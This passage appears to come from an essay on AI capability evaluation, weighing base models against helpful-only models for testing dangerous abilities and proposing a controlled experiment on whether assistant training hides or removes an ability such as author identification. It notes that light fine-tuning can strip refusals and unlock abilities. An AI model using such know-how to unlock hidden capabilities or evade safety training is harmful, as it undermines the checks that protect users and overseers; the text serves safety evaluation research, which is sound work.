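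Refusals are a more serious problem for testers, because an assistant may decline to help with a cyberattack that it could carry out. Those who doubt the value of testing base models expect that a little fine-tuning would remove such refusals. They would rather test a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to follow instructions without safety restrictions.

The case for testing a helpful-only model instead of a base model is stronger for agent tasks. A base model may fail because it doesn't understand the tools or never gives a usable answer, so its failure is weak evidence about how dangerous the model is. In the Lean prover example, the same base model proved either none of the theorems or almost a third of them, depending on the prompt. A helpful-only model avoids much of this problem and is closer to what a determined attacker would use.

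Base models are more useful for finding abilities that no one has thought to train or test for. For example, identifying who wrote a text is a privacy risk, but it isn't an obvious target for a developer's training. Light fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability only if testers suspect that it exists, and a base model's probabilities on ordinary text could lead them to suspect it.

Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters less to safety testers than to researchers who want to know what assistant training did. If fine-tuning on 20 examples is enough to make a model dangerous, anyone with its weights and those examples could do that fine-tuning.

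### A cleaner experiment

To find out what assistant training does to an ability, researchers would need to train several copies of the same base model, changing one stage at a time. One copy could have only SFT, another SFT and preference training, and a third SFT and reinforcement learning. Other copies should get the same number of updates on ordinary text, to show how much of any change comes from extra training of any kind. Each version would need several runs, because small differences could be due to chance.

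The task should also work without a chat format. For author identification, researchers could follow each unpublished text with "Written by" and compare the probability of the real author's name with those of 99 other names. They would need to correct for name length and the author's fame, for example by measuring how likely each name is after unrelated texts. They should put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each version, using texts they leave out of the final test.

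If the score falls after preference training but not after the same amount of training on ordinary text, preference training is the likely cause. The ability was hidden if a few worked examples restore the score, and more likely lost if the score stays down despite better prompts and brief fine-tuning. If the probabilities stay accurate but the model names the wrong person in chat, the problem is in how the model answers questions.

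The Olmo 3 checkpoints already allow part of this comparison, but more than one thing changes between checkpoints, so researchers would have to train the missing versions themselves.
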